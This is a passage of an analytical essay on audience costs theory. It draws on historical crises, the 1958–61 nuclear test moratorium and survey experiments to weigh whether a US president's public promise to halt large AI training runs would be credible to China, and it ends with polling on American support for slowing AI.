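In *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), the historian Marc Trachtenberg chose crises that involved great powers, at least one of them a democracy, and that ended without war. The course notes *Audience costs* list them, from the "War-in-Sight" crisis of 1875 to the confrontations over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. If public commitments by democratic leaders often make opponents give way, crises like these should contain examples.

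Trachtenberg looked for evidence that a leader had taken a public stand in order to make retreat too politically damaging at home. He also looked for evidence, which he thought more important, that the opposing government had recognized this and changed its behavior. A leader gains no bargaining advantage from a domestic penalty that the opponent ignores.

The Fashoda crisis of 1898 seems at first to fit the theory. A small French expedition had occupied Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and Britain wanted it out. During the dispute the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published the diplomatic correspondence. Politicians responded with such angry speeches that Salisbury could no longer make even minor concessions, and France withdrew.

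Trachtenberg argues that Salisbury probably had the opposite aim. Salisbury thought English opinion was overexcited and hoped the facts would calm it, leaving him freer to negotiate. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, add that before Salisbury published the letters, the public had become furious as soon as it learned of the French advance, and hard-liners in the cabinet were already pressing him to stand firm. Voters would therefore have punished a concession even if he had published nothing, so most of the penalty was not an audience cost.

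Slantchev defends audience costs theory but does not count Fashoda in its favor. In *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, he agrees with Trachtenberg that British military moves, not the speeches or published letters, made France withdraw. Trachtenberg thinks the French were foolish to try and forgot how weak their position was. Slantchev replies that the French parliament had funded the expedition by 477 votes to 18, and that France could reasonably hope for Russian support and an international conference.

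The Moroccan crisis of 1911 gives the theory more support. The German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Waechter, stirred up nationalist feeling at home to strengthen Germany's position against France. The British minister David Lloyd George then made a speech signaling that Britain would fight if Germany asked for too much. Germany settled for less than its public had been led to expect, and the government suffered serious political damage.

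In this case a leader deliberately created a domestic penalty and then incurred it. The penalty was real, but it didn't win the dispute, and Germany still backed down because a war with Britain and France would have been worse. A president who promised to halt large AI training runs could likewise accept a real penalty to avoid falling behind China.

### Why leaders are seldom trapped by their threats

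Snyder and Borghard studied crises after 1945, when opinion polls were often available. They looked for the cases most favorable to the theory, such as those with a clear ultimatum or with leaders who privately worried about punishment. They concluded that audience costs rarely matter much, and gave four reasons.

Their first reason is that leaders avoid threats they cannot get out of. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that committed a leader to anything new. Leaders use threats partly to find out how far an opponent will go, and committing themselves before they know could lead to an unnecessary war. Presidents also often avoid publicity altogether. Baum (2004) argues in *Going Private* that they tend to handle a crisis quietly when its strategic stakes are modest.

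Snyder and Borghard's second reason is that voters care more about the policy than about whether it matches what the leader said. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

Third, voters care about their country's honor whether or not the leader has threatened anyone. In November 1979 Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Early the next April, before President Jimmy Carter publicly threatened military action to free them, 71 percent of Americans agreed that the crisis made the United States look "weak and helpless". In December, after the threat and a failed rescue attempt, the hostages were still in Iran and 70 percent agreed. The hostage-taking itself humiliated Americans, and the unfulfilled threat seems to have added little to that.

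The fourth reason is that authoritarian governments seldom interpret a democratic leader's threats in the way the theory expects.

The first of these reasons applies less directly to a promise of AI restraint than the second. A president would want loopholes in a promise as much as in a threat, but treaty negotiators have months to remove them, while an opponent in a crisis does not. The second reason supports Nomikos's view that voters care mainly about outcomes.

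### The Suez ultimatum

Snyder and Borghard's clearest example is the Suez crisis. In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal, then run by a British- and French-owned company. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt to give them an excuse to seize the canal. When the invasion began, Britain and France gave Egypt and Israel 12 hours to pull back from the canal and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. They threatened to use whatever force was necessary if either country refused.

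Nasser refused. British and French aircraft bombed Egyptian airfields, and troops landed at the northern end of the canal. The United States then threatened to cut Britain off from dollars it badly needed. On November 6 the British and French stopped, having failed to impose the terms of their very public ultimatum.

Gallup asked the British public about the crisis throughout the autumn:

| When | Question | Yes | No |
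|---|---|---|---|
| September | Should Britain threaten to send troops if Egypt rejects its proposals? | 34% | 49% |
| November 1–2 | Is Britain right to take military action? | 37% | 44% |
| December | Was Britain right to take military action? | 49% | 36% |
| December | Was Britain right to accept the cease-fire? | 53% | 34% |

Just after the cease-fire, 53 percent agreed with Prime Minister Anthony Eden's handling of the situation. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of his health, and his party won a larger majority at the next election. Most of his critics attacked him for using force or for lying to Parliament about the arrangement with Israel. The Conservatives who complained that he had stopped too soon had wanted a tougher policy from the beginning. In France, Prime Minister Guy Mollet easily survived a confidence vote, and the share of people satisfied with him rose from 29 percent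 before the crisis to 39 percent the following March.

Suez is an imperfect example of an empty threat, because Britain and France did attack. Some voters may have thought that their leaders had done what they could. Snyder and Borghard reject this explanation. They point out that nobody in Britain argued that the brief operation had fulfilled the ultimatum, and that in Tomz's experiment a president who used some force before backing down lost more support. But Tomz's respondents did not read that a powerful ally had forced the president to stop, an excuse that the British public knew Eden had.

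The Cuban missile crisis gives more reason to think that leaders worry about consistency. In September 1962 John F. Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against placing offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned the next month that it was doing so, he told his advisers that he should have said the United States didn't care. But he had said the United States would not accept the missiles, and he thought that doing nothing would therefore increase the risks. It is unclear whether he meant risks at home or abroad. The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the problem was mainly domestic politics, but noted that Kennedy had promised only to act, without saying how.

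Snyder and Borghard accept that audience costs may have played a small part here. They argue that the public's dislike of Castro's Cuba had pushed Kennedy to issue the warning, so he would have faced heavy criticism for accepting the missiles even if he had never mentioned them.

### Whether democracies make more successful threats

If audience costs give democratic leaders an advantage, their threats should succeed more often than dictators' threats. Several statistical studies had reported this pattern, but Downes and Sechser (2012) reexamined the data behind them in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* and found little support for it.

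The main problem was that the datasets recorded international disputes of many kinds, and in a large share of them no leader had made a threat of the relevant sort. Suppose a dataset contains 100 disputes involving democracies, but a democratic leader made such a threat in only 10. A high success rate across all 100 would be weak evidence that democratic threats work. Downes and Sechser therefore also used data on explicit military threats and their outcomes, and found no relationship between a country's form of government and the success of its threats.

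That result does not rule out audience costs. Democracies might make harder demands, which would hide an advantage in credibility, and some dictators also face punishment from generals or party officials. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, points out that Fearon's model does not determine which governments have larger audience costs. Fearon suggested that democracies do, but only as a plausible working hypothesis. The finding means that Beijing would have little reason to trust an American president's promise of AI restraint merely because the president faces elections.

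### What the records could miss

The journal *Security Studies* published several replies to Trachtenberg in 2012. Slantchev's reply concentrates on two of his claims, that democratic leaders avoid firm public commitments to stay free to change course, and that opponents ignore the commitments leaders do make. Slantchev objects that leaders would have no reason to avoid commitments they could break without penalty. And if there is a penalty for breaking them, it is strange that opponents would keep ignoring them.

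The two claims can both be true if leaders exaggerate the danger or if opponents are badly informed. Snyder and Borghard support the second possibility with psychological research showing that people tend to see a foreign government as more united and less constrained by its circumstances than it is. Still, Slantchev's point limits what Trachtenberg can conclude, because leaders who carefully avoid clear promises are behaving as if voters might hold them to one.

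Slantchev also doubts the evidence that opponents ignore public statements. In 1878 Britain threatened war unless Russia softened the terms it had imposed on the defeated Ottoman Empire. Trachtenberg argues that British public statements had little effect on the Russians, because Prime Minister Benjamin Disraeli was willing to fight anyway if the terms were unsatisfactory. Slantchev replies that Russia still had to find out which terms would satisfy him. As evidence of Russian thinking, Trachtenberg cites the Russian ambassador in London, who advised his government not to be provoked by warlike British opinion. But the ambassador could have given that advice and still believed that British opinion made compromise harder for Disraeli.

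Others questioned whether historical research can settle the matter. Schultz had already shown that leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid incurring it. According to Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, in 2012 he compared audience costs to dark matter, which physicists cannot see but infer from its effects on things they can see. Snyder and Borghard think this defense goes too far, since leaders sometimes abandon their threats and historians can observe what happens next.

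Eden stopped at Suez because American financial pressure forced him to, not because he expected voters to be lenient if he broke his word, so the case suffers less from Schultz's problem than most.

Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share the historians' doubts about audience costs but find their evidence unconvincing. They argue that tracing a decision step by step through the records works much less well for studying audience costs than Trachtenberg believes. One difficulty is that ministers may not record what everyone in the room takes for granted. If a cabinet never considers backing down because doing so would obviously ruin it, the minutes may not mention voters.

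That silence is stronger evidence when the people in the room talked freely. Kennedy's advisers spoke openly about elections during the missile crisis, and he and his brother Robert agreed in private that the president would have been impeached if he had done nothing. Given that frankness, it is significant that they said little about voters punishing an unkept warning in particular. The same silence in the formal papers of a nineteenth-century foreign ministry is weaker evidence.

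Trachtenberg may also have missed some effects because he left out crises that ended in war, including those in which two leaders committed themselves publicly and then could not retreat. Slantchev suggests the 1962 war between China and India as an example. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, negotiated over their border in secret for years until the opposition forced him to publish the correspondence. The public was outraged, and the government refused to make concessions. Snyder and Borghard interpret the case differently, noting that Nehru favored a hard line throughout. They also note that he made the crucial decision to move troops forward at the end of 1960, when public interest in the border had died down.

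Jack Levy, who also replied to Trachtenberg, later studied Britain during the Schleswig-Holstein crisis of 1863–64 with Jayme Schlesinger. In 2021, they suggested that leaders may not always be aware of audience costs. Using them may be a skill that politicians learn. If so, nineteenth-century crises could be a poor guide to presidents who have grown up with opinion polls and television.

Trachtenberg returned to the subject in *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014) with a different way of choosing cases. He recommended looking for episodes that historians had already described in terms resembling the theory. Historians rarely care which political science theory is right, so their descriptions are unlikely to favor one. He applied this method to Kennedy, who had spoken strongly in public about defending South Vietnam, and concluded that Kennedy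 did not feel bound to do whatever it took to prevent its defeat. Bronwyn Lewis reached a similar conclusion about Richard Nixon, who she thinks wanted only a "decent interval" between the American withdrawal and South Vietnam's collapse.

The four scholars who commented on these essays agreed that audience costs explained little of either president's policy. Richard Betts, however, was only half convinced that both presidents had been ready to accept defeat. Robert Jervis and Fredrik Logevall stressed that domestic politics mattered a great deal to both presidents, but in broader ways than the theory describes.

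The critics have the stronger case about how much audience costs matter. Nobody in this exchange produced a clear example of voters who opposed a threatened action and then punished their leader for not taking it. The defenders are right that leaders act as though inconsistency will hurt them somewhat, and that a small penalty would often not show up in the records. Both findings fit the experiments, in which voters dislike inconsistency but often care more about the policy. On this evidence, a president who promised AI restraint would word the promise carefully but would probably still allow a training run that voters wanted.

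### The nuclear test moratorium

Snyder and Borghard deliberately left promises out of their study. Their most demanding test was whether a public had ever punished a leader for abandoning a threat that the public had opposed. The equivalent test for a promise of restraint would be whether a public that wanted the forbidden action had still punished a leader for taking it.

The nuclear test moratorium is the closest historical parallel to a halt on AI training. Rival powers agreed to stop using one method of developing a dangerous technology, each side said its restraint depended on the other's, and no inspectors verified compliance. On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was suspending nuclear tests, just after it had finished a large series of them. It reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain continued testing, which they did.

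On August 22, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop U.S. testing for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. He was willing to extend the pause a year at a time if inspections were working and the two sides were making progress on arms control. Britain made a similar offer, and the talks opened in Geneva on October 31.

The arrangement almost failed in its first week. The Soviet Union had resumed testing that autumn and carried out two more tests in early November, after the talks had begun. Eisenhower could have resumed American tests and truthfully said that the other side had cheated first. Instead, he declared on November 7 that the Soviet tests released the United States from its obligation, but that it would hold off testing for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped as well.

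The United States later extended its pause to the end of 1959. That August the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. On December 29 Eisenhower announced that the American moratorium would expire two days later. He said the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would not do so without announcing it first.

Eisenhower had therefore released the country from its promise without breaking it. He let a fixed term run out, said so publicly, and replaced the old promise with a narrower promise to give notice. A president who wanted to leave an AI agreement with little political damage could do the same.

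The United States refrained from nuclear testing for another 20 months. It had no promise in force, so fear of being punished for breaking one cannot explain its restraint. Better explanations are the continuing talks in Geneva, public anxiety about radioactive fallout, and the wish to avoid blame abroad for ending the pause.

Gallup's polls also suggest that voters were not enforcing the pause by 1961. In late 1959, about three quarters of Americans wanted to extend it. By the summer of 1961, before the Soviet Union resumed testing, supporters of new American tests outnumbered opponents by about two to one. Kennedy, who had become president in January, still did not order any, though doing so would probably have gained him support at home. He seems to have waited more because of foreign opinion, so an international reputation cost is a likelier explanation than an audience cost.

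In 1960 and 1961, during the pause, the Los Alamos laboratory ran a series of experiments in which small amounts of nuclear material underwent fission, releasing less energy than a pound of high explosive. Eisenhower had approved them, and officials did not regard them as weapons tests. His December 1959 statement had mentioned "laboratory-type experimentation", but the public learned the details only in the 1980s, so voters at the time could hardly have judged whether the experiments broke the promise.

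### The Soviet resumption and Kennedy's response

In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his nuclear scientists that tests would resume that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note warning that this would help the United States, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. The public heard nothing of the dispute. Moscow announced its decision on August 30, citing tension over Berlin and the nuclear tests that France, an American ally outside the moratorium, had conducted since 1960. The first test of the new Soviet series took place on September 1.

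Soviet citizens could not vote Khrushchev out, but he did face criticism abroad. In late October the United Nations General Assembly appealed to the Soviet Union not to explode a planned 50-megaton bomb. The Soviet Union exploded it three days later, so any damage to the country's reputation was too small to stop the test.

On September 3, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union give up tests in the atmosphere. The Soviets kept testing, and on September 5 Kennedy ordered the United States to resume testing underground, where it would produce no fallout. The first underground test took place on September 15. The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until the following April.

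Voters did not punish Kennedy for resuming nuclear tests, and his Gallup approval rating stayed above 70 percent that autumn. But we can infer little from this about how they would have treated a broken promise, because the American commitment had expired and the Soviet Union had resumed testing first. The Soviet government committed the only clear breach, and it did not answer to voters, so the moratorium is not a decisive test of whether voters punish leaders who break such promises.

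The nuclear test moratorium is more informative about how two governments deal with each other after one breaks a promise. In a televised address on March 2, 1962, Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had secretly prepared its tests while negotiating, and that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. Yet in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect most such tests with its own instruments. They left out underground tests because they had not agreed on how to inspect for them. The broken promise had made American leaders less willing to rely on Soviet assurances, but they could still accept a promise they could check themselves.

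This case differs most from AI in how the United States was able to respond. The Soviet Union's head start gave it experience and some improved weapons, but not a decisive strategic advantage. The United States still had a large nuclear arsenal and was testing again within two weeks. A country whose rival had gained a lasting lead in AI might be unable to catch up.

### Wilson and Johnson

Two American presidents campaigned on restraint, won, and then went to war. Their cases are a closer test of how voters react, although neither made as definite a promise as the president in the AI example.

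Woodrow Wilson's supporters campaigned in 1916 on the slogan "He kept us out of war". Although this was not a promise to stay out of the war, many voters surely took it as a sign that he would. He won narrowly. Germany announced at the end of January 1917 that its submarines would attack neutral ships without warning, and in March newspapers published a German proposal for an alliance with Mexico against the United States. On April 2, Wilson asked Congress to declare war. The Senate agreed by 82 votes to 6 and the House by 373 to 50.

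Some voters did turn against the war. In November 1917 the Socialist Morris Hillquit won about a fifth of the vote for mayor of New York on an antiwar platform. Wilson's party lost control of both houses of Congress a year later, when the war was almost won. But farmers were angry about controls on wheat prices, and leading Republicans were attacking Wilson for being too soft on Germany. Without opinion polls, historians cannot separate the effect of these complaints from that of resentment over the 1916 campaign. But many of Wilson's strongest critics clearly thought he had kept out of the war for too long.

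Lyndon Johnson came closer to making a promise. In October 1964 he told an audience in Akron, Ohio, that he was not about to send American boys to do the fighting that Asian boys should do for themselves. He won the election by a landslide. The following March he sent Marines to South Vietnam, and in July he announced that he was raising the number of American troops there to 125,000.

Most Americans accepted this at first. When Gallup asked in the late summer of 1965 whether sending troops had been a mistake, about a quarter said yes and about 60 percent said no. By August 1968, after three years of casualties without victory, more than half said yes, and Johnson had already decided not to run again. The breach was the same in both years, so opinion must have changed mainly because of how the war was going.

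The record also contains evidence that Johnson feared being seen as inconsistent. In April 1965 he secretly approved a more active role for the Marines in National Security Action Memorandum 328, which called for avoiding early publicity and said the changes should be understood as "gradual and wholly consistent with existing policy". Trachtenberg's critics might hope to find a document like this, since it shows a president trying to hide a gap between his words and his actions. But although the fear of punishment made Johnson conceal the escalation, he still went ahead with it.

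Johnson's earlier promise may still have hurt him later. Journalists began to write about a "credibility gap" between what his administration said about Vietnam and what it did, and the phrase became more damaging as the war went on. Voters who had overlooked the broken promise in 1965 had more reason to resent it once they regretted the war. The penalty for breaking a promise of AI restraint might be delayed in the same way.

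## Whether a rival government would count on the punishment

A president's fear of voters can reassure Beijing only if Chinese officials believe in it, whatever American voters would actually do. Suppose Beijing thinks an American president is as likely to be insincere as sincere, and that a sincere one would certainly promise to halt large training runs. If it expects voters to punish a breach so severely that only 30 percent of insincere presidents would risk the promise, the promise should raise its estimate of the president's sincerity from 50 to 77 percent. If it expects voters to care little about a breach, and thinks 90 percent of insincere presidents would make the promise anyway, the estimate should rise only to 53 percent.

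Snyder and Borghard found that authoritarian governments rarely interpret democratic threats as audience cost theory predicts. Later researchers have used experiments to study how the recipients of threats interpret them.

### Whether outsiders expect voters to object

Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, ran Tomz's experiment from the adversary's point of view. In October 2025 they gave 1,404 Americans a story about a foreign country that objects to a US military base in a neighboring state. Some read that the foreign country's leader threatened to remove the base by force, then did nothing when the United States refused to leave. Others read that the leader made no threat and took no action. Respondents then judged whether people in the foreign country approved of how their leader had handled the situation.

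The empty threat lowered this perceived approval by 28.6 percentage points, so outsiders do expect a foreign public to object when its leader backs down. The drop was 27 points when the country in the story was a democracy and 30 points when it was a dictatorship, a gap that chance could easily explain. Before they learned how the crisis ended, respondents also judged whether an attack was likely. A threat raised the share who thought so by 22 points for the democracy and 24 points for the dictatorship.

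These results support only part of what the theory needs. Respondents estimated disapproval, but disapproving citizens cannot always punish a leader. Since the answers were much the same for a dictator as for an elected leader, many respondents may have had public embarrassment in mind rather than a lost election. A Chinese official would also have to judge whether an American president would lose votes over the disapproval, and whether the president would give up a valuable training run to keep them. The survey also prompted respondents to think about the foreign public, which an official under pressure may not do.

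Outsiders might even overestimate the punishment. Tomz's American respondents reacted roughly half as strongly to an empty threat by their own president, though the two scenarios differ too much for an exact comparison.

Takei and colleagues surveyed citizens partly because samples of officials are usually too small to detect a modest effect. In an earlier study they cite, members of Israel's parliament judged a country's resolve much as the American public did. But they also cite Keren Yarhi-Milo's finding that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. Historians' accounts of the Cuban missile crisis suggest that Khrushchev gave little thought to Kennedy's domestic position.

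The experiment concerned threats, and a rival government may expect the public to react differently to a broken promise of restraint. A public might well feel let down by a leader who made a threat and then backed down. But if Americans learned that a secret training run had put them far ahead of China, a Chinese official might expect them to applaud.

### How a broken promise affects trust abroad

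Foreigners themselves can also stop believing a country that breaks a promise. In May 2024 Takei had 1,515 American adults read about a massive military buildup by either China or Japan. Half of each group also read that the buildup could be seen as breaking an earlier commitment, to a "peaceful rise" in China's case and to military restraint in Japan's. Respondents then rated from 1 to 4 how likely they would be to believe that country's commitments in the future.

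| Country building up | Average belief, no mention of a commitment | Average belief, told of the broken commitment | Share likely to believe it, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.10 | 1.71 | 31% and 13% |
| Japan | 3.07 | 2.91 | 84% and 79% |

China lost 0.40 points and Japan about 0.17. Americans apparently forgave an ally more readily than a rival, perhaps because a stronger Japan seemed useful to them. The results on Takei's other measures were less consistent. Learning about the broken commitment slightly lowered trust in the Chinese government but had no detectable effect on whether Americans wanted to work with it, and China did not clearly lose more than Japan on any of these measures. Only 17 percent of those who read about China's broken commitment correctly answered a later question about whether the story had mentioned it, possibly because the others took "committed"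 to refer to China's present behavior. The main results were similar when Takei excluded everyone who had answered wrongly.

This study measures an international reputation cost, though Patell and Guest cite it as evidence about audience costs in general. The respondents were Americans judging two foreign governments, so the results cannot show that Chinese citizens would punish Xi for breaking a promise, or that American voters would punish a president.

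Fewer than a third of Americans expected to believe China's commitments even when nobody had mentioned a broken one, which suggests that rivals have little trust in each other's promises to begin with. If Chinese citizens regard American commitments similarly, a president who broke a promise of AI restraint would have less trust to lose in China than among allies.

In *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade*, Schweinberger (2022) reports parallel experiments in the United States and China with 4,181 people in total. In both countries, people trusted the other country less after hearing that it had broken its trade promises, and news of broken promises changed opinion more than news of kept ones. In a further test, misconduct in military affairs and human rights also reduced support for trade. An American president might therefore need years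 of kept promises to build trust among the Chinese public, and could lose some of it in a dispute unrelated to AI.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), studied what makes people believe a powerful rival that promises not to ask for more. They had 1,028 Americans act as policy advisers in an imagined crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China also said it looked forward to peaceful relations afterwards. Some respondents read that China was militarily superior in the region, and others read that the United States was. Respondents also read that China had either honored an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for further concessions.

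Chinese superiority made respondents believe the threat more, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and the assurance less, by about 0.2. A record of honoring the deal with Vietnam raised belief in the assurance by about 0.3 points without weakening the threat. It also made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist China's demand. Part of this effect may be a response to aggression rather than to the broken promise, because the version of China that broke its deal had also bullied its neighbor.

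A promise not to use an AI lead against a rival becomes less believable as the lead grows, which is when the rival most needs to believe it. In this experiment, a good record more than made up for the loss of credibility, but the stronger side had only regional superiority. A decisive strategic advantage would be much larger, and no country has a record of holding one and sparing its rivals.

Chinese officials could also look at whether the United States has kept its past assurances. Cebul and colleagues recount that before Muammar Gaddafi dismantled Libya's nuclear program in 2003, he sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. Eight years later the United States intervened militarily against his government, arguably breaking its word.

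A record of restraint mostly helps with the information problem, by suggesting that a country's aims are limited. Cebul and colleagues note that it can ease a commitment problem only if the country values its reputation too much to sacrifice it. A government about to gain a permanent lead over its rivals might not expect to need their trust again. Reassuring them would be easier if they were unsure whether it would gain such a lead or use it against them, and Patell and Guest consider this uncertainty more realistic.

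### Costs that a rival can see

If foreign officials find it hard to predict voters, a president could back the promise with a cost that is easier to judge. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds installment costs and reducible costs to the familiar pair of sunk costs and tied hands. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's territory, fall due over time whether or not the leader keeps their word. Leaders pay reducible costs at once but can offset some or all of them later by doing what they said. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters has already spent some of the money a war would require, so its threat to fight becomes more believable.

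Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each respondent read a scenario in which Country X threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. X's signal carried one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
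|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

When the costs were low, only reducible costs made the threat more believable. A small sunk cost or a small penalty for backing down (tied hands) did no better than none, perhaps because a half-hearted signal suggests that the leader lacks resolve. When the costs were high, sunk costs and tied hands also helped, but the evidence for installment costs was weak.

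The advantage of reducible costs is smaller than it first appears. A threat with no cost should be equally believable under every heading, but the no-cost scores range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording must have affected the answers. Reducible costs started from the lowest score, and at the low level they were still no more convincing than tied hands. The experiment shows that a small reducible cost can add credibility, but not that it is a more believable signal than a small penalty at home.

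Quek's tied-hands result for small losses suggests that if voters would punish a president only lightly, announcing the promise in public might add nothing to what Beijing already believed. However, the 12-point penalty that Levy and colleagues found cannot be placed on Quek's scale. Quek's respondents also knew exactly what X would lose, whereas Chinese officials would have to guess.

Quek tested only threats, but his definition of reducible costs covers promises too. Suppose the United States deposits $100 billion with a neutral bank, which returns $10 billion for every year in which inspectors confirm that no American training run has exceeded the limit. After a breach, the bank keeps the rest. Beijing could read the terms instead of having to predict how American voters would react. But after seven years of compliance only $30 billion would remain at risk, so the deterrent would weaken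 as AI advanced. A president who expected a decisive advantage from a breach might be willing to lose even the full $100 billion.

Khrushchev's behavior in 1962 gives some reason to prefer visible costs. According to Quek, one of the key pieces of intelligence Khrushchev received just before he proposed a peaceful settlement was a report that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. He could understand what those preparations meant even if he did not understand Kennedy's voters.

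### Whether China's leaders could bind themselves

A mutual halt also requires Washington to believe Beijing. Xi faces no competitive election, but in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, Weeks (2008) argues that most autocrats depend on powerful insiders who can remove them. These insiders can make a leader's word credible only if they are able and willing to act together against the leader, they think badly of a leader who backs down, and foreigners can see that the leader is vulnerable.

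The hard part of removing a leader is getting ministers to act together. A minister who joins a successful plot may gain influence under the next leader, but one who acts alone may go to prison. A plot's success therefore depends on whether its members can sound each other out safely. Khrushchev did not control the Soviet secret police, the KGB, and his colleagues secured its cooperation before they removed him in 1964. Nearly all of them kept their posts afterwards. Saddam Hussein used Iraq's intelligence services to find his critics and filled high offices with relatives and loyalists, who would have fallen with him.

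Weeks tested the argument on international disputes between 1946 and 1999 by measuring how often a country answered a challenge with military action. A country that believed the challenger would fight should have been more likely to let the challenge pass. After accounting for military strength, geography and other influences, Weeks estimated a 27 percent chance of a military response when the challenger was a stable democracy, and about the same when it was a single-party government such as China's. The chance was 48 percent when the challenger was a "personalist" ruler, who personally controls the security services and senior appointments. Downes and Sechser's criticism applies here too, since many disputes in data of this kind involved no explicit threat.

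Since 1999, China has abolished the two-term limit on its presidency (in 2018), and Xi has removed several of its most senior generals. By Weeks's criteria, a leader who can dismiss potential rivals has less to fear from them, so Washington should probably give less weight to elite punishment than the older data suggest.

Secrecy would protect a leader less from these insiders than from voters. Weeks points out that a leader could hardly hide a retreat from them, even without a free press, and the same should be true of a large secret training run. But some of them would probably have approved the run, and all of them could expect to share in the power it brought. They would therefore have more reason to punish Xi for keeping a promise while the United States pulled ahead than for breaking it.

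Ordinary Chinese citizens object to broken commitments. *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li and Chen, 2018) reports a survey of 5,375 Chinese adults, who were younger, better educated and more urban than the general population. In a repeat of Tomz's experiment, an empty verbal threat raised disapproval of the government by 12 points, compared with 16 in the United States. If the country had fought and lost soldiers before backing down, the increase in disapproval doubled to 32 points in the United States but barely rose in China, to 13.

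Li and Chen also tested a promise. Some respondents read that China had promised to join a United Nations peacekeeping mission and then sent nobody, or sent troops and withdrew them halfway. Disapproval was on average 8.7 points higher than when China had stayed out from the start. About 62 percent of those who objected and gave a usable reason mentioned China's international reputation or credibility. Because this was a promise to act, the result is weak evidence of how people would react if China broke a promise to hold back and gained by it. Han and Fu's experiment on broken pledges of restraint provides more direct evidence.

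It is uncertain how disapproval would reach the government. In one of Li and Chen's surveys, just over half of critics said they would express their displeasure by forwarding posts online, and about a quarter said they would do nothing. The government has reason to worry that online anger could turn into street protests. But Li and Chen cite research showing that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism while removing posts that might bring people together to act, and those are the posts a leader has most reason to fear. Communist Party members also punished empty threats less than other citizens did (6 points versus 11). That fits poorly with the idea that insiders hold the leader to account, although most members are far too junior to remove a leader.

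Many foreign governments now routinely monitor what Chinese people write online about their countries, according to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*. American officials could therefore notice anger over a broken promise, but they would also know that Beijing has ways to calm it. Two survey experiments in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019) found that Chinese citizens disapproved of inaction after an explicit threat to use force but approved of vague threats that the government did not carry out. Approval also rose when the government presented restraint as a way to succeed later.

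Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, identified other ways to make a retreat acceptable, including invoking China's peaceful identity and stressing the economic cost of war. They suggest that Chinese leaders may want more room to maneuver in a crisis. That room helps them avoid wars but makes their promises harder to rely on, because a government that can talk its public out of punishing one reversal can probably do so again.

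Quek and Johnston found that these efforts failed only when the leader backed down in response to American military threats. Approval then fell below its starting level, especially among nationalists and hawks. If Washington tried to force China into an AI halt, Chinese leaders might therefore lose support at home by accepting the halt and gain support by abandoning it.

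## What voters want from AI policy and from the race with China

A US president who ended a halt on AI training could lose support even if nobody minded the broken promise, because many Americans want AI development to slow down. This disapproval would not be an audience cost, since a president who had never promised anything would face it too. But the president would still weigh it, so the decision would depend partly on how many voters want restraint and how many would give up a lead over China to get it.

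### Support for slowing down

In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same month, found that 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

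The AI Policy Institute asked about something closer to a promise of restraint. Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 82 percent of the 1,007 likely voters it surveyed in June 2026 agreed that companies should hold off on smarter-than-human AI until they could show they could control it, while 8 percent disagreed.

The institute campaigns for AI regulation. Its press release about an earlier survey, AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), quotes a policy advocate saying "we need AI legislation now". The wording of the question probably raised the figure too, because respondents saw a reasonable-sounding statement with no argument against it. Respondents could also agree with the statement and still support the president's training run, because in the running example the advisers say they can control the new system, which is the condition the 82 percent wanted companies to meet.

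Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The institute asked likely voters about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than existing ones, which would last until research proved such systems safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21 percent.

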